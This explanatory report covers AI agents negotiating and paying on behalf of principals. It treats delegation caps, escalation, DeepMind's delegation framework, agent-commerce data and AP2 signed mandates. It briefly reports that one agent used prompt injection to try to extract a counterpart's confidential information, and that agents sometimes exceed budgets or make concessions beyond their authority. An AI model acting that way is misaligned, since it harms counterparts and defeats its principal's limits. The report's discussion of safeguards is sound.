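# Delegation, deference and escalation when AI agents trade with other AI agents

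## The three choices an agent faces in a deal

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task over many steps without a person directing each one. Most agents today run on a large language model (LLM), which reads and writes text, and have access to tools such as a web browser or a payment account. People and firms have begun to let agents shop for them. The agent looks for a product, asks for quotes, negotiates the price and sometimes pays. The seller may also use an agent, in which case the two programs settle the deal and the buyer and seller may never communicate directly.

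An agent's *principal* is the person or firm it acts for. Its *counterpart* is the agent on the other side, which serves a different principal. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) takes its definition of agency from the economist Stephen Ross, who wrote in 1973 that an agency relationship arises when one party acts for another "in a particular domain of decision problems". This covers both an estate agent selling a house and a program buying a coffee machine. The principal gives up only the decisions in that domain and keeps the rest. *Delegation* is giving an agent the authority to decide something within stated limits. The *mandate* is the statement of what the agent may do: which goods, up to what price, by when and on what conditions.

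At each step of a negotiation, an agent can decide the point at hand itself. It can also *defer*, letting the counterpart's claim or judgement settle the point instead of its own, or *escalate*, stopping to hand the decision to a human or to a supervisor who stands in for one.

The underlying difficulty is what economists call the principal-agent problem. A principal cannot see everything the agent does or knows, and the agent may have reasons to do something other than what the principal would want. An estate agent on a 2% commission earns only $200 by holding out for another $10,000, so she may well advise a quick sale. An AI agent earns no commission, which seems to remove the conflict of interest, but the conflict can return if the company that supplies the agent takes a cut of the sale. The gap in information remains either way. *Project Swap* (Anthropic, 2026) measured part of this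 gap. Employees of Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, each brought a book to give away, chatted with Claude for about five minutes about their tastes, and sent a Claude agent to swap the book with other people's agents. The agents' rankings of the books matched their owners' rankings on 61% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. Anthropic concluded that the market fell short mostly because of what the agents did not know about their principals, and much less because of how they traded. This suggests that an agent can bargain well and still pursue something its principal doesn't want, although the stakes were low and every agent came from one developer.

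### Buying a used espresso machine

Suppose a café owner gives her agent a mandate to buy one used espresso machine in working order, for no more than $4,000, by Friday. A used-equipment dealer has told its own agent to accept no less than $3,400. These limits are the *reservation prices*, the most a buyer would pay and the least a seller would accept. Neither agent knows the other side's limit. Any price between the two leaves both sides better off than no deal, and negotiators call that range the zone of possible agreement. At a price *p*, the café gains $4,000 − *p* and the dealer gains *p* − $3,400. These gains always add up to $600, so the price only determines how the two sides split that amount. If the dealer's minimum were above $4,000, no deal would be possible.

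The café's agent opens by asking what the dealer has in stock. It can do this alone, since its mandate covers the question and asking doesn't commit the café to anything. The agent's only real decision here is whether to mention the budget. If the dealer's agent learns that the café would pay up to $4,000, it has little reason to settle for less, and the dealer may get the whole $600.

The dealer's agent replies with an offer of a five-year-old machine for $4,200 and says a technician replaced the boiler seals in March. The café's agent can respond to the price on its own. On the seals, it can ask for the technician's invoice and judge for itself, defer to the dealer's agent by taking the statement as true, or ask the owner whether she wants a mechanic to look at the machine first.

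Next the café's agent bids $3,500. The dealer's agent comes down to $3,900 and says machines of this age sell for about that much. The café's agent raises its bid to $3,650. If it did so because it now believes the dealer's agent about the going rate, it has deferred. If it kept its own view of what the machine is worth and raised the bid to keep the dealer interested, it made an ordinary concession. The message is the same either way, so an owner who reads only the bids cannot tell which happened.

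The dealer's agent then offers $3,700 and mentions that the machine needs a 240-volt, 30-amp circuit. The mandate doesn't cover wiring. The dealer's agent says most cafés have such a circuit, but deferring would be a poor choice because the dealer, who probably did know more than anyone about the boiler seals, knows nothing about this particular café. Escalation is clearly the right choice, since the owner can answer in ten seconds once she looks at her phone.

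While the café's agent waits, the dealer's agent proposes a bundle of the machine and a grinder for $4,300. This is over the $4,000 limit, so the café's agent cannot accept, but it can refuse or escalate. Refusing settles the matter on the café's behalf, while escalating leaves it open until the owner replies. Both keep the agent within its limit, but refusing may lose a grinder that the owner would gladly have bought, and escalating takes up her attention and gives another buyer time to take the machine.

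Real systems already contain both options. Business Standard's *JPMorgan, Hyundai Card test AI agents that can execute forex deals* describes a November 2026 trial in which an agent for Hyundai Card, a South Korean card company, asked an agent on JPMorgan's blockchain platform to convert and transfer currency. The bank's agent checked the requesting agent's identity and authority. It automatically carried out transactions within the authorised limits, while requests outside them either went to a human or were rejected.

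The owner confirms that she has the right circuit, and the café's agent accepts $3,700 for the machine alone. That price is the midpoint of the range and leaves each side $300 better off. The agent had a last chance to stop and ask before accepting. Whether it should have asked depends on how the owner wrote the mandate.

### When the counterpart is also an agent

Human dealers also have opposed interests and secrets, but these work differently on a language model because it receives the counterpart's messages as text, the same form as its principal's instructions. A hostile counterpart can exploit this by hiding commands in an offer, which security researchers call *prompt injection*. Michelle Vaccaro of Harvard Business School ran more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents, and in one of them an agent used prompt injection to try to extract confidential information from the other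 side, according to The Insider's *Anthropic научит ИИ-агентов самостоятельно заключать сделки и разрешать споры с компаниями*, a Russian-language summary of a Financial Times report from October 2026.

An agent may also reveal secrets without being attacked. Cognizant's *How AI Agents Can Negotiate and Transact on the Open Agentic Web* (2026) gives the example of a hotel booking in which the guest has a private maximum price and the hotel a private minimum. An LLM agent might reveal the figure, agree to a bad price or make concessions beyond its authority. Cognizant, an IT services company, had an interest in describing this risk because it was presenting its own remedy, in which fixed code rather than an LLM decides whether the two limits allow a deal. Even so, in the café's case, one careless sentence about the budget could raise the price from $3,700 to $4,000.

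Speed is a more recent difference. Two agents can trade a dozen offers in the time it takes the owner to unlock her phone, so any question to her holds up everything else. Mistakes can also spread before anyone notices them. In a 2025 essay, researchers at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) cited the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms reacted to one another and contributed to a 15-minute fall in the US stock market that cost about $1 trillion. LLM agents are harder to predict than those algorithms, which followed known rules, because the same input can produce different outputs.

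Both agents may also run on the same model. Suppose the dealer's agent puts the market price at $3,900 and the café's agent independently gives the same estimate. If one model produced both figures, their agreement is weak evidence that the price is right, because any error in that model would affect both. Across a market, many agents could also move together. PYMNTS's *What Happens When 10,000 Treasury Agents Make the Same Decision?* (2026) reports a warning from Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, that agents managing company cash could create "herd behavior" if they come from similar models and pursue similar objectives.

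Finally, a human may never read the exchange. SIPRI's researchers mention reported cases in which two AI systems developed their own language, which people mostly could not follow. More often, the messages are in plain English but nobody reads them. Some designs keep a record. The system that the bank BNY built for a trial with Microsoft stores the agents' messages, the control checks and the human decisions, according to PYMNTS's *BNY and Microsoft Let AI Agents Haggle Over Treasurys*. A record doesn't stop a payment, but it helps the owner find out afterwards why her agent paid what it did.

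Testing has lagged behind these problems. SIPRI's researchers pointed out that AI companies mostly evaluate their own models one at a time, and that no framework required or enabled them to test how agents from different companies behave together. Developers are also still working on the basic questions. The Financial Times, citing two unnamed sources, reported that Anthropic was consulting law firms about how hard an agent should push, when it should ask its user for confirmation and how far it should trust other agents, according to a summary in The Insider. Anthropic declined to comment.

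### How much of this trade existed by late 2026

The deals closest to the café's were experiments. In November 2026 BNY and Microsoft announced that their agents had negotiated the price of a US Treasury trade, which the companies billed as the first of its kind and a proof of concept. Microsoft's treasury department described the limits of an acceptable transaction to its agent, and the two agents negotiated within those limits, according to the Business Times' *AI agents in bond market arrive with a stealthy Microsoft trade*. A control layer let both sides confirm that they understood the terms in the same way, and humans approved the result. JPMorgan and Hyundai Card moved no real money, and their agents did not haggle; the companies plan to test negotiation in the first half of 2027. At an event in Abu Dhabi in October, agents bought coffee and merchandise and paid one another for services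 without human approval, for a total of just over $1,000, according to Khaleej Times' *AI agents start spending real money, signalling new commerce shift* (2026). In Anthropic's earlier Project Deal, agents trading employees' belongings reached 186 deals worth a little over $4,000. Professional traders who spoke to St. Clair (2026), in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*, expected the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships to keep them in work for a while.

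New marketplaces form a second group. PYMNTS's *OKX Launches Marketplace for AI Agents to Do Business* (2026) reported that the cryptocurrency exchange OKX opened one in June 2026 where agents hire and pay each other. Optable, an advertising technology company, introduced another on October 8 that connects advertisers' buying agents with publishers' selling agents. Publishers there keep control of prices and deal approvals, according to AdExchanger's *Optable's Agentic Marketplace Bets That AI Agents Can Return More Dollars* (2026), which reads like sponsored content. Neither article includes trading volume.

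The reported numbers are much larger for x402, a payment protocol that Coinbase introduced in May 2025. A program requests something online, the server replies with a price, and the program pays in a stablecoin, a digital token pegged to the dollar. *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that the analytics company Chainalysis counted more than 138 million such payments on Base, a blockchain that Coinbase incubated. Over 87% were for less than 10 cents, and no person approved them individually. But the buyer typically pays a posted price, so there is little to negotiate, and the protocol doesn't require the buyer to be an AI agent.

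Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, grouped digital wallets that shared a source of funds or other links, then checked whether each payment reached anyone outside the payer's group. About 21% of the payments were fictitious, because the money went back to the same wallet or circled within a closed group. Another 64% stayed inside a linked group, which could be deliberate inflation or a platform's internal bookkeeping. Only 15% went to a recipient outside any group the researchers could identify. Hodge (2026), in *Who's Actually Paying?*, written for the analytics company TRM Labs, estimated how much of the trade came from agents rather than ordinary scripts. After removing self-payments and other suspicious flows, he attributed between 0.6% and 7.5% of the remaining value to agents. He acknowledges that his test may miss agents that buy one service over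 and over, because it counts a payer as a likely agent only if the amounts vary. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* (2026), which uses adjusted figures, gives a lower total.

| Source | Coverage | Payments | Value | Estimate of genuine activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grigera Naón | Base, to the third quarter of 2026 | over 138 million | – | – |
| Ling and colleagues | Base, September 2025 to June 2026 | 136.7 million | $44.1 million | $0.19 million to $20.3 million between independent parties |
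| Hodge | Base, Solana and Polygon, from May 2025 | 198.9 million | $52.7 million | $0.15 million to $1.9 million from likely agents (calculated from his percentages) |
| Visa | x402 since May 2025 | 109.6 million | $15.0 million, adjusted | – |

The ranges are wide, but even their upper ends are small for what its promoters call an economy. The raw count of payments is a particularly bad guide to its size. Ling and colleagues calculate that anyone could reproduce all 136.7 million payments for about $356,000 in network fees, and the intermediaries that relay the payments cover those fees.

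For ordinary retail, the best available figure is a forecast by the research company eMarketer, cited in Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* (2026), that agents would complete $1.44 billion of US online retail sales from start to finish in 2026. The forecast does not separate shops that had their own agent from shops with a normal checkout. Few sellers seem ready to use their own agents. In a Gartner survey that Digiday also cites, 30% of senior marketers had designed interfaces or workflows for agent transactions. Buyers are cautious too. In a survey by the identity company Okta, 67% of consumers said they were unlikely to let an agent complete a purchase without reviewing it first.

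No one seems to have measured ordinary purchases in which agents acted on both sides, partly because sellers often cannot tell who is buying. PYMNTS's *The Agent Advantage* surveyed merchants and found that none of those selling through their own site or app could consistently trace visits from AI tools to completed purchases, and 12% could not tell agents from human visitors at all.

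## How much to let the agent decide

Before the café's agent contacts any dealers, the owner has to decide how much it may settle without her. If she fixes every detail in advance, she gets no benefit from what the agent learns about the market, but without any limits it may buy a machine she would never have chosen. Economists have studied this trade-off since the 1970s, mostly with managers and officials in mind, and their basic answer is simple enough to work out by hand.

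### Freedom up to a cap

In 1977, the economist Bengt Holmström described a principal who needs a decision whose best value depends on facts that only the agent knows ("agent" here has its broad economic sense). The agent's preferences differ a little from hers, and she cannot pay the agent to set them aside, so she can only control which decisions she allows. As Ball and Gao (2023) recount in *Benefiting from Bias*, Holmström proved that in a simple case she should allow every decision within one continuous range, and later economists extended the result to many other cases. If the agent always prefers a higher number than she does, she only needs to set a cap.

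Suppose the owner has not yet picked a machine. The right amount to spend depends on what is for sale and lies somewhere between $3,000 and $4,000, with every amount equally likely. After searching, the agent knows the right amount, but the owner does not. However, the agent always aims $100 too high, perhaps because the company that supplies it takes a cut of the sale. The harm from a mistake grows with the square of its size, so spending $200 too much or too little is four times as bad as being off by $100.

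Without a cap, the agent overspends by $100 whatever it finds. A cap of $3,900 makes no difference when the right amount is below $3,800, because the agent already aims below the cap. Above $3,800, the agent spends $3,900. This cuts the overspending from $100 to $50 if the right amount is $3,850, but means the café spends $100 too little if the right amount is $4,000.

The best cap balances these gains and losses. Whenever a cap *c* takes effect, the café spends exactly *c*, so *c* should equal the average right amount across those cases. With a bias of *b*, the cases run evenly from *c* − *b* to $4,000, and their average is the midpoint:

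*c* = (*c* − *b* + 4,000) / 2, and therefore *c* = 4,000 − *b*

The same answer comes from minimising the average squared error directly. That error has a constant part, *b*², for right amounts below *c* − *b*, and a part that depends on the distance from the cap for the rest:

average squared error = [(*c* − *b* − 3,000)*b*² + *b*³/3 + (4,000 − *c*)³/3] / 1,000

Its derivative with respect to *c* is [*b*² − (4,000 − *c*)²] / 1,000, which is zero when the cap lies exactly *b* below $4,000. Taking the square root of the average squared error turns it back into dollars:

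| Rule | Agent aims $100 too high | Agent aims $300 too high |
|---|---|---|
| No cap | $100 | $300 |
| Best cap | $93 (cap of $3,900) | $232 (cap of $3,700) |
| Fixed spend of $3,500 | $289 | $289 |

With the small bias, letting the agent decide provides almost all of the benefit, and the cap adds little. With the large bias, giving the agent complete freedom is slightly worse than fixing its spending at $3,500, so delegation is worthwhile only with the cap. At a bias of $500, the formula gives a cap of $3,500. The agent would never choose to spend less than that, so the cap leaves it no discretion and it always spends exactly $3,500.

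### What the result depends on

The average is the midpoint here because the right amounts are evenly spread. Ball and Gao's general condition is that the cap should be the decision the owner would prefer given that the cap takes effect. This also holds for uneven spreads, provided that high amounts do not become rare too quickly. For a bias of $100, the probability density can fall by at most about 1% per dollar. If it falls faster, the owner might do better to forbid some amounts in the middle of the range as well.

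Squared loss penalizes overspending and underspending equally. A café short of cash might consider overspending much worse. If overspending were four times as bad as underspending by the same amount, the best cap for the $100 bias would drop from $3,900 to $3,800.

The bias also has to be roughly constant. According to Ball and Gao, Melumad and Shibano showed in 1991 that an agent whose bias changes sharply with circumstances should get just two options. The principal also has to know the bias, which a café owner probably doesn't. *Optimal Delegation Under Unknown Bias* (Tanner, 2018) found that one cap for all agents remains best when large mistakes hurt the principal disproportionately enough. Otherwise she gains by letting the agent choose between different terms of discretion, because its choice reveals its bias. Laussel and Long (2019) studied voters who do not know what policy a future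 politician will favour, and concluded that they should set both a floor and a cap. The café owner would also need a floor if she feared that her agent might spend too little and buy a machine too small for the morning rush. Laussel and Long also found that the allowed range should widen as the principal becomes less certain of the facts. The same is true in the café example, where the best cap for the $100 bias would rise to $4,400 if the right amount could lie anywhere from $2,500 to $4,500.

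So far the agent has known the right amount without effort. Ball and Gao's own contribution is an economic model in which the agent has to investigate to learn it. The agent chooses how hard to investigate, the principal cannot observe this, and more effort gives a better chance of learning the facts. An agent that learns nothing will pick its favourite guess, the average right amount plus its bias, which is $3,600 in the café's case. If the bias is small enough, the principal should forbid decisions close to that guess and keep a cap as well. This gap in the permitted amounts makes ignorance worse for the agent, so it investigates harder. Ball and Gao even find that a principal may prefer a slightly biased agent to an unbiased one. The biased agent's favourite guess differs from hers, so she can place the gap where it hurts the agent more than it hurts her.

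It would be odd to tell a shopping agent that it may spend $3,500 or $3,700 but not $3,600. The gap is useful only because the principal cannot see the agent's effort, and with software she often can. She could ask for three comparable listings and check that they exist. But a supplier that charges a flat fee and pays for the computing still has a reason to cut searches short.

Two other differences matter more for AI agents. In the theory, the agent gets discretion because it knows more than the principal. A shopping agent may know more about prices, but Anthropic's book-swapping trial suggests that it can know much less about what its principal likes. Such an agent will sometimes spend too much and sometimes too little, and a price cap guards only against spending too much.

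The economic model also gives the agent no way to ask to exceed its cap, but a real agent can escalate. How well this works depends on the agent's bias. An agent that aims $100 too high would want more than $3,900 in one purchase out of five. An agent that aims $300 too high would want more than $3,700 in three out of five, so the owner would make most of the decisions herself.

### When the owner decides only on paper

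In practice, an agent may decide much more than its mandate formally lets it. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. Real authority depends on who has the information. If the owner has to approve every purchase but knows only what her agent tells her, she will usually approve what it recommends, which leaves the agent with most of the real authority.

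Aghion and Tirole examine several factors that affect a subordinate's real authority, including the superior's workload and the urgency of the decision. Trade between agents adds to both. A busy owner may receive a question while customers are queuing at the counter and another buyer is interested in the machine. If she has to make every decision, she therefore has less control than it seems, and she might keep more by reserving a few decisions that she has time to consider.

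They also point out that real authority encourages a subordinate's initiative. This is an important reason to give discretion to employees, who work harder on decisions they expect to control. It matters much less for a program that will search ten websites whenever someone tells it to. The main reasons to give an AI agent discretion are the information it has and the time it saves.

### Judging the task

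The theory describes a task by a single number, the amount to spend. A real purchase involves many decisions, and the owner might sensibly leave some of them to the agent and keep others. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) offers a way to decide which to leave to the agent. The framework, by three Google DeepMind researchers, covers people who delegate to AI agents as well as agents that delegate to other agents or to people. In their view, handing over a task also means handing over authority and responsibility for it, so both sides need clear roles and limits. They list eleven characteristics of a task, which the table applies to the café's purchase.

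| Characteristic | What it describes | The espresso machine |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | Number of steps and the reasoning they need | Moderate: search, compare, bargain |
| Criticality | Harm if the task goes badly | Up to $4,000, plus lost sales if the machine fails |
| Uncertainty | Unclear facts or doubtful success | High for the machine's condition |
| Duration | Time the task takes | Until Friday |
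| Cost | Expense of carrying out the task | Small compared with the price |
| Resource requirements | Tools, data and people needed | A payment account, perhaps a mechanic |
| Constraints | Operational, ethical and legal limits | The price limit and the deadline |
| Verifiability | Ease of checking the result | Easy for the price, hard for the boiler seals |
| Reversibility | Ease of undoing the effects | Easy for a question, hard for a payment |
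| Contextuality | Background information needed, and how sensitive it is | The café's layout, wiring and budget |
| Subjectivity | How far success is a matter of taste | Moderate: the owner has to like using it |

Being able to check results matters most when the owner divides up the work. Tomašev and colleagues propose that nobody should delegate a task without a way to check the result. If a task is too vague to check, or checking it would take too much time or money, the delegator should break it into smaller pieces until each one has a definite test. For example, an owner could replace "Find a good machine," which is too vague to check, with "Find five machines under $4,000 with a written service history," and then choose among the five.

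When an agent fails at a delegated task, the right response depends largely on whether the delegator can undo the effects. If so, the system may simply give the work to another agent. If the effects are permanent and the stakes are high, it should stop at once or escalate to a human. Tomašev and colleagues also want agents to get explicit confirmation before any irreversible or high-consequence action. Very subjective tasks need repeated human feedback because only humans can judge whether the result is good.

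The steps of a purchase can differ in how reversible they are and in other ways, so it makes little sense to give the agent the same freedom at every step.

The framework also adjusts authority to the agent's record. An agent that has earned little trust would face mandatory oversight and caps on the value of its transactions, while one with a strong reputation would work with little intervention. This resembles the economists' cap, although trust here covers competence as well as motives. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could build a good record by accepting only easy tasks, and they suggest credentials for particular skills in place of one overall score. Twenty successful orders of coffee beans, for example, would be weak evidence that an agent can judge a used boiler.

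Permissions follow the same pattern. An agent could hold standing permission for routine work that is easy to undo. For high-stakes work, it would get access only for the duration of the task, with human approval where appropriate. When an agent sub-delegates, it should pass on only the permissions that the smaller task needs. For example, a search agent that finds listings for the café's agent doesn't need the café's card details.

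Tomašev and colleagues accept that this procedure is not always worthwhile. Below what they call a complexity floor, the effort of negotiating terms, writing a contract and checking the result can exceed the value of the task. They recommend skipping the procedure for short tasks with low stakes and predictable results. They don't put a figure on the floor, but a rough example illustrates it. If preparing a careful mandate takes the owner half an hour, which she values at $30, the effort is reasonable for a machine worth up to $4,000. For a $25 box of filters, it would cost more than the goods, so she should just order the box or give the agent a small standing allowance.

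*Intelligent AI Delegation* is a proposal and reports no experiment, so Tomašev and colleagues do not show that owners who follow it lose less money than owners who set a simple spending limit. They also give no method for weighing the eleven characteristics against each other. When a task is critical but easy to check, or trivial but irreversible, the person writing the mandate has to decide which characteristic matters more. The list is most useful as a set of questions to ask before handing over a task.

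### What people choose, and what they earn

*Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, February 2026) provides some experimental evidence on how much people are willing to delegate to an agent. In its online study, 243 people bargained in groups of three. Each player held coloured chips with private values and could gain by trading. On each turn, one player proposed a swap and the other two privately accepted or declined it. If both accepted, the software picked one of them at random for the trade. Each game lasted nine turns, and players received a bonus that depended on their gains.

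Every group played three games, each with a different form of help from the same language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The *Advisor* recommended a move, which the player could change. The *Coach* commented on a move that the player had drafted. The *Delegate* made the move, and the player could not edit or veto it. Players could choose on every turn whether to use the AI, and they could not see whether the others used it.

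When participants were asked which form of help they would want in another game, 44% chose the Advisor, 19% the Delegate, 15% the Coach and 21% none of them. Many who preferred the Advisor said they liked to keep control.

Groups with access to the Delegate nevertheless earned the most. In an earlier study, groups without AI had achieved about 54% of the largest possible gain. Access to the Delegate raised that by 8.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for the Coach and 0.6 for the Advisor. Zhu and colleagues call the Delegate's effect significant in their abstract, but its p-value rises from 0.033 to 0.10 after their correction for making three comparisons, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. Comparing with an earlier study is also less reliable than comparing with a control group recruited at the same time.

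In games with the Delegate, players who never used it for a proposal earned the most, at 21.8% of their group's maximum. Players who did use it for proposals earned 20.1%, and the average player without AI earned 17.9%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the Delegate's generous proposals improved the market for everyone. They also warn that skilled bargainers, who would have done well anyway, may have preferred to play by hand. The non-users' advantage over players without AI was not statistically significant after correction.

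The researchers attribute the Delegate's lead to a "human filter", meaning that people in the other modes ignored good suggestions or made them more cautious. Players changed about 29% of the proposals they requested from the Advisor before submitting them, and more of those changes shrank the trade than enlarged it. Only about 30% of players changed an offer after receiving the Coach's advice. But the filter doesn't explain the whole lead, because accepted trades that began with AI help were almost as numerous in Advisor games as in Delegate games, and worth almost as much. The larger difference was in trades that players proposed entirely by hand, which were worth more in Delegate games. The 60-second turn limit may also have favoured the Delegate. The model took more than ten seconds to respond, and players with the Advisor or Coach had to read its answer and act in the time left.

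The game's main limitation as a guide for the café is that it gave every player exact values for the chips. The agent had no tastes to discover and no wiring to ask about, so human control could add little except caution. The result supports letting an agent bargain alone once its principal has stated precisely what she wants. It is much weaker evidence about cases where she has left something out.

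In Delegate games, the players let the AI make about half of their proposals but only about a quarter of their decisions to accept or decline. A café owner might similarly let her agent make offers but decide herself whether to accept a deal. Zhu and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the agent acts on its own after a delay, during which the user can veto the move, but they did not test it.

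### The café's mandate

If the owner pays a flat fee for the agent and its supplier takes no share of the sale, she has no particular reason to expect a bias towards expensive machines. The formula then puts the cap at $4,000, which is both the top of her range and her reservation price. If the supplier earned a commission, she could let the agent buy on its own up to $3,900 and require it to ask her first for prices between $3,900 and $4,000.

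| Item | Instruction |
|---|---|
| Goods | One used espresso machine in working order |
| Price | No more than $4,000, including delivery |
| Time | Authority ends when the café closes on Friday |
| Condition | The seller must describe the machine's age, repairs and known faults in writing |
| Alone | Ask questions, request documents, make and refuse offers, and accept one offer that meets every condition above |
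| Ask first | Extra goods, any price above $4,000, and anything these instructions do not cover |
| While waiting | Keep talking, but commit the café to nothing; without a reply, let the offer lapse |
| Private | The $4,000 limit and the Friday deadline |
| Other agents | May search for listings, but may not make offers or pay |
| Payment | One payment, only to the seller named in the deal |
| Record | Every message, with a reason for each change in the bid |

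The instructions don't mention wiring because the owner didn't think of it. The agent must still ask her about it, because a rule requires it to ask about anything the instructions don't cover. Without that rule, the agent would have to guess whether her silence meant permission. The same rule covers the grinder.

The mandate also allowed the agent to accept $3,700 without asking the owner, provided that the dealer had described the machine in writing and the owner had answered the question about the circuit. Tomašev and colleagues would probably want a final confirmation, since the purchase is hard to reverse. But the owner has decided that she can afford a loss of this size and would rather not lose the machine to another buyer before she checks her phone. An owner with less money to spare could move acceptance from "alone" to "ask first" and leave the rest of the mandate unchanged.

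The record should help her see whether her agent raised its bid as a tactic or because it believed the dealer's claim about the going rate. She should treat the agent's stated reasons with some caution because, as Tomašev and colleagues note, a language model's written reasoning doesn't always match the process that produced its answer.

The agent also needs an escalation threshold, a level of confidence below which it should ask the owner even about matters within its authority. The dealer's agent may require a signed version of the mandate before it considers an offer. Because agents sometimes exceed written budgets, the owner should set the same $4,000 limit on the payment account, where the agent cannot change it.

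## Proving to a counterpart what an agent may do

The café's owner has written her mandate, but the dealer has no reason to believe it exists, because any program can claim to be buying for a café. Asking the program whether it has permission doesn't help, since an impostor would also say yes. If the dealer's agent accepts $3,700 from a program that nobody authorised, the dealer takes the machine off sale, perhaps turns away another buyer, and may have to return the money when the real owner disputes the charge.

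Ordinary online payment avoids the problem by assuming that a person clicked the button. Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops open authentication standards, points out that this leaves today's systems with little support for authority delegated to software.

Signed credentials can supply the missing evidence. A *digital signature* is a code computed from a message with a secret key. Anyone can check it with the matching public key, and the check fails if the message has changed since it was signed. A *credential* is a signed statement about a person or program, such as "this key belongs to the café's owner", from a party the reader already trusts. The dealer's software can therefore confirm, without telephoning the owner, that she approved certain limits and that nobody has altered them since.

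### What the owner signs in advance

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025. It released version 0.2 on April 28, 2026, according to PPC Land. That version added support for purchases an agent completes while its user is away, and Google donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance at the same time.

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* divides an agent's authority into two signed records. The *checkout mandate* covers the goods and goes to the merchant. The *payment mandate* covers the money and goes to the companies that handle the payment. Either can be *open*, setting limits for a deal that does not exist yet, or *closed*, applying to one finished deal. Articles about the first version, such as PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*, use the older names "intent mandate" and "cart mandate".

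If the owner wants the agent to buy while she is busy, she signs two open mandates, one for checkout and one for payment. The agent drafts them and repeats back what it believes she wants. She then reviews the drafts on a *trusted surface*, a screen run by ordinary code with no language model in it, and confirms them, for example with a fingerprint. The signed mandates include the agent's public key, so a thief who copies them cannot use them without the agent's secret key. The payment mandate also refers to the checkout mandate, which stops anyone from spending the money on a different order.

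The café's open payment mandate could allow one payment of up to $4,000, from one card, to any of a few named dealers. AP2 recommends the shortest expiry that still lets the agent finish. In its example of an agent buying $199 shoes, the mandates last one hour.

The checkout mandate is harder to write for a used machine, because the standard limits on goods match identifiers, usually stock numbers, and no stock number covers "any used espresso machine in working order". The café's agent could search first and then ask the owner to sign for three specific listings, any one of which it may buy. Developers can define new kinds of limit, but software must treat any limit it does not recognise as failed. An unusual condition could therefore block the purchase at any dealer whose software does not support it.

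The signature may also come from someone other than the owner. In one version of AP2, she signs with a credential from an outside issuer, such as her bank. In the other, the company that supplies the agent signs for her after she consents on the company's own screen. The second version is simpler to set up, but every dealer then has to decide which suppliers to trust, and a supplier that earns a commission on the sale is not impartial.

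### From the agreed price to the payment

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the specification itself, leaves catalogues and changes to the order to other protocols. Its part begins when the two agents have agreed on $3,700:

1. The dealer's system writes down the machine, the price and the terms in a *checkout* and signs it. The signature commits the dealer to those terms.
2. The café's agent fills in a closed checkout mandate and a closed payment mandate, and signs both with its own key. Each contains a *hash* of the dealer's checkout, a short code that would come out differently if anyone changed the document.
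3. The agent sends the open and closed payment mandates to the credential provider, such as the digital wallet that holds the café's card. The wallet checks the signatures and compares $3,700 with the $4,000 limit. If everything fits, it issues a payment token for this sale.
4. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandates to the dealer. The dealer's software checks that the hash matches its current checkout, and that the owner allowed this dealer and this machine.
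5. The dealer's payment processor checks that the token belongs to the same checkout and takes the payment. The dealer and the processor each return a signed receipt.

If the owner is present, she needs no open mandates. The trusted surface shows her the finished deal, and she signs both closed mandates herself. The other companies then run much the same checks on her signature instead of the agent's.

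The dealer or the wallet can also turn an unattended purchase into an attended one. If its software cannot confirm that a deal fits the owner's limits, it returns an error, and the agent has to bring her back to approve the final terms. The seller's side can therefore force an escalation even when the buyer's agent is confident. AP2 mentions that a merchant might do this when a request has no specific stock number, which could easily happen with a used espresso machine.

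Splitting the authority in two also helps keep the owner's reservation price secret. Her $4,000 limit is in the payment mandate, which the dealer's agent doesn't need. The café's agent reveals only the parts of the checkout mandate that the dealer has to check, so the dealer doesn't learn which other machines were on her list. The card network can see the amount and the payee but gets only a hash of the order. The documentation for UCP, a checkout protocol that can carry these mandates, describes the checkout mandate as the proof that "protects business" and the payment mandate as the one that "protects funds".

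The dealer might still learn the $4,000 limit if it is also the payment processor. AP2 lets a merchant fill both roles, and in the example flow the processor receives the open payment mandate. By then the dealer would have signed for $3,700, too late to raise the price of this machine, but it would know the limit the next time the café needed equipment.

### What each record can settle

| Record | Signed by | Seen by | Question it helps to answer |
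|---|---|---|---|
| Open checkout mandate | Owner, or her agent's supplier | Dealer | Did the owner allow this machine and this dealer? |
| Open payment mandate | Owner, or her agent's supplier | Wallet, network, processor | Did she allow this amount and this payee? |
| Dealer's checkout | Dealer | Café's agent | What did the dealer promise, and at what price? |
| Closed checkout mandate | Agent, or owner if present | Dealer | Did the café's side accept those terms? |
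| Closed payment mandate | Agent, or owner if present | Wallet, network, processor | Was the payment for this order? |
| Checkout receipt | Dealer | Café's agent | Did the dealer accept the order? |
| Payment receipt | Processor | Café's agent, wallet, network | Did the payment go through? |

If the owner says she never agreed to spend so much, the payment mandates show what she authorized. The checkout the dealer signed likewise shows the agreed price if the dealer later claims it was $3,900. AP2 supplies these records as evidence but leaves the procedure for resolving disputes to others.

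The evidence covers only what the parties put into the documents. The dealer's agent mentioned the new boiler seals in a chat message, and no signature in this process covers the chat. Since AP2 does not prescribe the contents of a checkout, the café's agent could refuse to proceed until the dealer adds the machine's age, repairs and known faults to the checkout. The dealer's signature would then prove that the dealer made the claim about the seals, but not that a technician replaced them.

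### Card networks and authenticated delegation

Mastercard and Google have also developed Verifiable Intent, which does a similar job for card payments. The Paypers' *Mastercard and Google launch Verifiable Intent* describes a tamper-resistant record that links the buyer's identity, her instructions and the agent's action. The buyer, the merchant and the card issuer can consult the record in a dispute, but each sees only the information they need. Verifiable Intent follows AP2 closely, so it complements AP2 more than it competes with it.

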